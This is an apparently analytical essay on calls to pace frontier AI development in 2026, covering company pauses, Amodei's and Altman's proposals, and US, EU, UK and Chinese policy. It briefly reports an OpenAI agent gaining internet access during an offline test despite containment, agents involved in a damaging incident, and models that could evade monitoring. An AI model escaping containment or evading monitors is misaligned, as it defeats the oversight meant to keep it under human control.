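In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI models behave as their developers intend) at Anthropic, echoed the warning.

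Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. The acceleration of research and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind about slowing down. The agents had caused little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He treated the incident as a warning to the whole industry, since Anthropic's own models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents.

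Amodei's plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination would be legally difficult.
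3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was also the only one it could take alone.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said they agreed with Amodei. Of the four men, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, while some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

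Agreeing on restraint committed the companies to little, because nobody had yet proposed a specific speed. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, described their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Embedded evaluators could help by showing each company what its rivals were doing. But they can confirm that a company is keeping to a slower pace only if the company has said what that pace is.

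OpenAI paused again that month. On 20 September, one of its agents got limited internet access during a test that was supposed to be offline. The company disclosed this five days later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped any use of them with tools, a broader halt than the first. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences.

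During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk*. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described the company's new offline training environments and how it had used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

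The second pause was short, but it is the clearest case of an AI company stopping because something had gone wrong. It also gives some reason to doubt the first pause, which lasted two weeks. That was enough time to install new safeguards but not to find out whether they worked. OpenAI announced better containment on 18 August, and an agent got past it about a month later.

### The November proposals

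Amodei and Altman each published another proposal on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, AI's great benefits, and his belief that careful developers can build it safely.

This argument rests on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", a theory of how one company can make the others safer. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. A company that stopped building models would lose most of this influence. Amodei concedes that the theory creates a problem, because the leading company has the most influence, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

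He proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the industry. Under the speed limit, a company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.

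Anthropic did less on its own, since its experimental wait lasts only 14 days. The promise does not prevent the company from using the new model for safety research during that time.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wanted the delay in order to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

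Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued instead in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds human abilities. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose that control, and wanted every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

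OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards the limits with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity is attractive because different companies could all report it. But companies would have to test their models on the same text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

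In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. This is more definite than Altman's "at some point", but almost four years later he had still not said when that point would be.

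### How much time Anthropic's measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated how long these measures would delay two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table shows median estimates from Lifland, who stresses that the uncertainty is large.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
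|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait is generous, since it assumes the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model. The project's single estimate for the six-week delay in pretraining is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because Anthropic would continue its research in the meantime and have better methods when pretraining starts.

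A six-week delay can still hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering what his company might lose to its rivals, not how much longer the world would have to prepare, which is what the AI Futures Project measured. A company that slows down alone can lose a lot to its rivals while giving the world very little extra time. The six weeks may be more useful for their stated purpose of finishing work on security and alignment.

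Häggström made a simpler calculation about the 14-day wait. He supposed that Anthropic would no longer be able to control AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits would then total 84 days, less than three months, even assuming in Anthropic's favour that no progress happened during them.

In practice, research would continue with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model would do what they could have done in 11.2 days with the new one, so each wait would delay research by 2.8 days, and six waits by about 17. If each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay it by seven days, and six by 42. These speeds are invented, but the example illustrates why the wait matters more as AI takes over more of the research.

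These delays look small by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to work on alignment. By the AI Futures estimates, the 14-day wait provides at most about a month of that time, and the law he proposes provides two to five months. He describes the wait as a first step and might say the same of the law. An agency with the power to lengthen the waiting period could eventually provide much more time.

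### Should a company slow down alone?

Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic will not adopt even the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which people in the field were debating that November.

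StanislavKrym (2026) quoted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In the discussion, a commenter called RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic with an argument against stopping alone. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. On this argument, a company that stops alone makes the outcome worse.

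This assumes that stopping would not change what anyone else does, which supporters of SURA dispute. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then be better if it had more than a 57% chance of leading the others to follow, because 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.57 is about 0.8. Few people would be that confident. But if Anthropic's chance of success were 65% instead of 80%, the threshold would fall to about 14%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how safely Anthropic can build AI at its present speed, which its own leaders are poorly placed to judge impartially.

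Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the risk can become very small with little help from international agreements, and he is much less confident of this. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI models helping them. He also prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research to Amodei's threshold rules. A cap would apply all the time, while threshold rules would require officials to judge whether each model's safeguards were good enough.

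In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the Race to the Top itself. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so the first race does not make up for the second. He also argues that Anthropic does not need to be in front, since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place. Mowshowitz does support parts of the proposed law, including the provision that complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

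The argument against stopping alone also does not justify waiting only 14 days before using a new model for research. A company that can delay pretraining by six weeks could probably wait longer than that. If each model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back by 12 days of progress per model. These losses would add up over several models, and they would be larger if the models improved faster. But a company can slow down a good deal without dropping out of the race.

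### Commercial motives

Some observers suspect that these announcements are good for business. Karpf's point that Anthropic called for a slower race while winning it also applies to November, when the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the measures to hurt the company much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

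Nobody outside the company can rule this out. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that people have accused it of hype and of seeking rules that would favour it. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes does not.

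Commercial pressure also works against slowing down. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and Martin expected the market to discourage any company that sincerely intended to slow down. Altman announced that same weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, a delay that is hard to explain as a way to make money. The 14-day wait is also poorly suited to protecting a lead, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and would rarely affect a company that was catching up.

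### Were the companies' conditions good ones?

Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both named conditions under which they would stop. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. OpenAI had promised to pause at the Critical level of hacking ability, and it stopped some work when its Astra model seemed to reach that level. Naming a condition in advance is better than explaining it afterwards, as Amodei did with 2023. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its policy by August because models were reaching levels that had been mostly hypothetical to the policy's drafters in 2023.

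Outsiders can observe some of these conditions more easily than others. They know that Astra may have reached the Critical level because OpenAI told them. Embedded evaluators should make such claims easier to check, and could also check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days. They would find it harder to tell whether people can "still monitor" a model, because a model that evades monitoring may look like one that hides nothing.

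Since 2023, some conditions for restraint have improved and others have worsened. Researchers now have models worth studying, which was Amodei's main requirement. But the companies that ignored the 2023 letter did not use the next three years to build ways to check on one another, and in July 2026 their own employees were still saying that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. Slowing down has also become more expensive. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would now affect people far outside the industry.

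Both companies did act when they judged that the time had come. OpenAI stopped the most work when it had direct evidence that its containment had failed. Its most open-ended measure was the hold on its largest planned training run. In August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but it did not say how much would be enough.

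## What have governments said about timing?

Amodei's plan for pacing AI, published in September 2026, needed governments because companies that agree on a common speed may break competition law, and no company can bargain with China. By then, governments had already considered limits several times. Most had said that limits should wait, for reasons that varied with their position in the AI race, though some had adopted other kinds of controls in the meantime.

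### California and Paris

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and undergo outside audits, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he thought a bill based on cost and size might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

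Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Few people who make the timing objection can claim, as he can, to have named what was missing, commissioned it and acted when it arrived. The new law was weaker than the vetoed bill, since it did not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

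Vice President JD Vance gave a broader reason for waiting at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". In Collingridge's terms, this was the early period, when a technology is still easy to change, and Vance treated AI's youth as a reason to leave it alone. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

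### How Mythos changed American policy

The administration changed its practice in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from pursuing innovation without guardrails to beat China. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

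An executive order in June set up a scheme under which companies may give the government access to frontier AI models 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials settled the details in August but shared them with only a few companies.

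The same government had already gone much further in June, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Anthropic was releasing new public models again by November. Still, sixteen months after Vance's speech, American officials had restrained the deployment of frontier AI without passing a law or waiting for China to do the same. They restricted existing models and did not try to slow the building of new ones.

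### "They can slow down any time they want to"

When the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slowdown in September, Republican leaders told them to go ahead without the government. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he was willing to recall members for a vote "if we had a solution", but said that the companies did not agree on what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less than they did. He also feared that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

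Two days later Johnson told reporters that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a slowdown that would give China the lead would do so whether the companies chose it or Congress ordered it. Johnson may have expected that no company would slow down much by choice, or he may have objected only to compulsion. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also supported independent auditors and more transparency, which would take little time.

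Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, cared even more about the lead. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In early September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But his answer to the companies was mainly about liability. He accused them of warning about human extinction while asking the government to shield them from lawsuits, and said, "They can slow down any time they want to." The president's science adviser said much the same, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026).

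Bessent was right that a company should not escape responsibility by announcing that its product is dangerous. But the companies had said that each feared slowing down alone, and telling each one that it is free to stop does not address that fear. Liability is also a poor deterrent against the largest harms, since no court could make a company pay for them. President Trump was more dismissive, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

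### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that companies training frontier models should have:

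1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

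The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. They did not say what would have to happen first, so nobody can tell when that time has come. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Sixteen days earlier, Johnson had cited the companies' disagreement about guardrails as a reason for Congress not to act. The companies had now agreed on some guardrails, and the administration used that agreement in place of a law.

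### The Sanders–Casar bill

Some Democrats wanted to act at once. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive action now" to slow development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching proposal that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

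In November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban that waits for superintelligence may come too late, but it is hard to ban the precursors without also banning ordinary products. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That would be closer to the line the mirror-life scientists drew, because it would forbid one dangerous step and leave most of the field alone. Officials would still have to decide how much a company may use AI models in its research before it counts as self-improvement.

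### Delay in Brussels and London

The European Union passed its AI law and then postponed part of it. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay, and a European Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no pause". In September Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, said the high-risk stage should wait until Europe better understood its drawbacks. In November the Commission proposed a delay.

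The European Commission's main reason for proposing a delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start a few months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. The Parliament and the member states preferred to keep only the fixed dates, which are now 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

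A final date prevents a condition from postponing a rule forever, although the EU had a fixed date before and moved it. This delay is not an example of Europe backing away from limits on frontier AI, because it left in place the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025 and include assessing and reducing the most serious risks of the most capable models.

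Britain has put off legislating on AI. The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. In a speech on 30 November, published by the government as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

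Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a domestic bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). This order makes some sense, because most frontier companies are American or Chinese, so a British law could do little about the pace of the whole field, and the G20 presidency at least gives the effort a date. But Britain can draft a law while it negotiates, and it would be more persuasive in asking others to accept independent checks if it already required them. If the tipping point is as near as Burnham fears, it may also arrive before negotiators finish a compact in late 2027.

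### China's answer

Many Chinese commentators treated the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to keep a lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, several argue that Amodei and Johnson want the same thing by different means. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that a leader who is finding it harder to stay ahead will want the others to slow down. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a value of about $2 trillion, and that the company had recently committed to buying more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon alone. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that large companies can absorb the costs of testing and audits more easily than newcomers can.

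Part of this criticism is fair. Amodei had called for both pacing and tighter controls on chip exports to China, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see a plan in which both countries slow down and only one keeps its full supply of chips. Events have counted against other parts. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down", but OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and stopped more four days after Qi's article appeared. Anthropic later delayed its next model.

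The Chinese government's response was milder. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. According to the Global Times investigation, he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. In the words it quotes, Guo neither accepts nor refuses limits on speed, though some reports describe his answer as a rejection of the slowdown.

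The plainest refusal came from Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "Development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026) relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao would, however, restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are close to the systems that worry Amodei and Altman.

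Others on the panel complicated Gao's position. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the speed of development, and proposed treating AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. That comparison implies more restraint than either country now practises, because a regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If Xue is right, a restriction that covers only dangerous systems may come too late.

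At the same forum, Shen Xiangyang, who chairs the host university's council, called on governments to turn broad principles into clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. Shen said that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The report did not mention the dispute about slowing down.

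Chinese official texts have favoured some limits on AI for years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and a national safety framework of September 2025 listed loss of control among the risks to prevent. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July 2026 that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide the technology. Andrew Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist, went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where he, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit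 human approval and help.

In practice, China already controls releases more tightly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The authorities care most about political content, so these rules are weak evidence of how China would treat a dangerous capability. Still, the view that "development is paramount" has not stopped the state from making companies wait.

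### Two objections to different limits

American and Chinese officials accuse each other of wanting to win, and both are partly describing the same arithmetic. Suppose Chinese companies, at their present speed, would need six months to reach today's American level. If the Americans slow to half speed and the Chinese do not, the Chinese catch up in twelve months, which is what Johnson fears. If both slow to half speed, the Chinese need twelve months to reach today's American level, so the American lead lasts twice as long, which is Ma's complaint.

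Johnson objects to slowing down alone, so a joint slowdown would meet that objection. Chinese critics object to a joint slowdown on terms set by the leading country, and they would have much less to complain about if that country slowed down first or offered something in return, such as chips. The naval powers faced a similar problem in 1921, and Katō accepted a smaller fleet for Japan only after the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their Pacific bases.

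American leaders mostly say that companies, not the state, should set the pace, while Chinese advisers assume that the state may set rules but do not want Americans to choose them. American officials are also franker about negotiating from strength. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent says he does not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. That makes the lead a reason to talk now, while it exists, but Johnson and Trump have used it as a reason not to accept limits.

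### Is there really a race?

These arguments all assume a race with a winner. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that even if nobody was racing, talk of a race could make rivals more fearful, less willing to cooperate and more likely to neglect safety, and so help to start one. One precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union was behind, but the claim helped to justify a large American build-up.

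In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy fits this reading fairly well. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, rising to 90% by 2030, but no date for surpassing human intelligence. A country that mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy would lose less from a limit on the most advanced models than American officials suppose.

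The competition is still real. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has said the company is trying to build AI with general human abilities. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026. Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies copy the abilities of closed American models by training on their output (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If Chinese companies keep up largely in this way, slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too.

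Losing the race could also matter a great deal. The first government to control models much better than Mythos at finding software flaws could break into its rivals' power grids and military networks before those rivals had fixed the flaws. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. People who fear a world in which an authoritarian government holds that advantage have a real concern.

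The large gain from finishing first gives a government a strong reason to refuse a long halt that its rival will not join, but a weak reason to refuse a short delay that would use up only part of its lead. It also gives both governments a reason to want inspections, since in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal needs closer monitoring as the gain from cheating grows. But a country gains nothing by finishing first if it cannot control its model.

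### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the American government announced a dialogue on "superintelligence" and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

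It is unclear how much the September meeting settled. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as something Washington would propose. The same day, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but wanted more cooperation with China. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

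The leaders seem to have said more in Shenzhen than they put in writing. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese government's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent announced a further agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

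This compares poorly with an earlier meeting in Lima in November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their published accounts. Neither could verify that the other was keeping this narrow promise, but each could hold the other to its wording.

An alert channel may be useful before a limit on AI, but it does not itself limit AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. By then they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for five years, whereas American and Chinese officials have not begun to negotiate over the speed of AI development. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

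## Is it better to slow AI development early or late?

Some people who say "not yet" do want AI development to slow down, but think a slowdown will do more good later. A pause does some harm whenever it happens, so they would save it for the months when researchers can learn the most, perhaps just before models become too capable to control. Others want to start slowing down now, because they doubt that anyone can stop at the right moment without preparation.

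### What could people have done with more time in 2023?

Amodei dismisses the pause proposals of 2023 by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that models that year were too weak to teach researchers much, whereas current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Opponents of a pause said much the same in 2023. They argued that researchers improve a safety method by testing it on a model and fixing its failures, and that a pause would leave researchers with nothing newer than GPT-4 to test it on. They also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and mostly wrote theory. The opponents thought much of that theory turned out to be irrelevant to later models.

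This is a good answer for alignment research, but the time could also have gone to other work. The 2023 letter asked companies to spend six months writing shared safety rules with independent experts. Neither those rules nor the tools for checking compliance required a more capable model. Amodei borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from bank supervision, which existed in 2023, and inspectors can learn to count chips without knowing what anyone will train on them. People could have spent the three years since then building those tools.

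But companies and governments could have built them while still training models. They mostly didn't, so a six-month pause might also have been wasted. The experience of 2023 is therefore stronger evidence that people should have prepared for restraint than that they should have paused.

### The case for waiting

Factories would keep making chips during a pause in AI training. Opponents of a pause warned in 2023 that the computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Companies could use the added computing power all at once when the pause ended. This stock of unused potential, which AI researchers call an overhang, could make progress after the pause faster and harder to manage than if there had been no pause.

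In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year, even before counting the help from better models. If the leading developer pauses for 36 months at the start and then returns to full speed, it finishes in month 39.6, covering in 3.6 months what would have taken 18. The three-year pause delays the finish by less than two years and leaves much less time to notice problems along the way.

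By the same equations, a 12-month pause delays the end by only about five months if it comes at the start, but by nearly 12 if it comes just before the end.

Even so, whether Gan's results favour waiting depends on how fast AI would advance without a pause, which nobody knows. Researchers keep learning about safety during the pause, and what they learn lowers the risk at every later stage. In the main version of the model, a leader that pauses alone reduces the chance of catastrophe most by pausing at the very start of the 18 months. If the period takes 36 months instead, the best time to start is month 14.8. Both starting points are late by the standards of 2023, because the period begins only once AI can automate machine learning engineering.

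The size of the overhang is uncertain too. Companies that could not train new models might buy fewer chips, as Gan acknowledges. An agreement could also limit compute directly, though that would be harder than limiting training because people use the same chips for many other things.

Supporters of waiting also worry that a pause may win political support only once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and the first is that it comes too early. If nothing seems to have been at stake, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. Unheeded warnings can also lose credibility when no catastrophe follows.

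A false alarm can use up support for later restraint, but it does not always do so. The danger that halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 turned out to be minimal, yet fifty years later biologists readily agreed not to make mirror bacteria. It probably helped that the 1974 halt was short and narrow. People who lost jobs or savings because of an AI pause might be less forgiving.

Finally, a pause might never end. In 2023 some critics feared that only something close to a world government could enforce a worldwide ban, and that such a government might become a permanent tyranny. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three kinds of pause that carry this risk to different degrees:

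- A leading developer can use up some of its lead on extra precautions. This pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, and needs no new authority to enforce it.
- A government can impose a moratorium. It can last longer, and is more likely to outlive its purpose if it comes from a political movement that treats the whole idea of superintelligence as shameful.
- Governments can agree on an international ban. If they enforce it tightly, nobody anywhere can continue, so a temporary ban could become permanent. If they enforce it loosely, development continues in the least cooperative countries.

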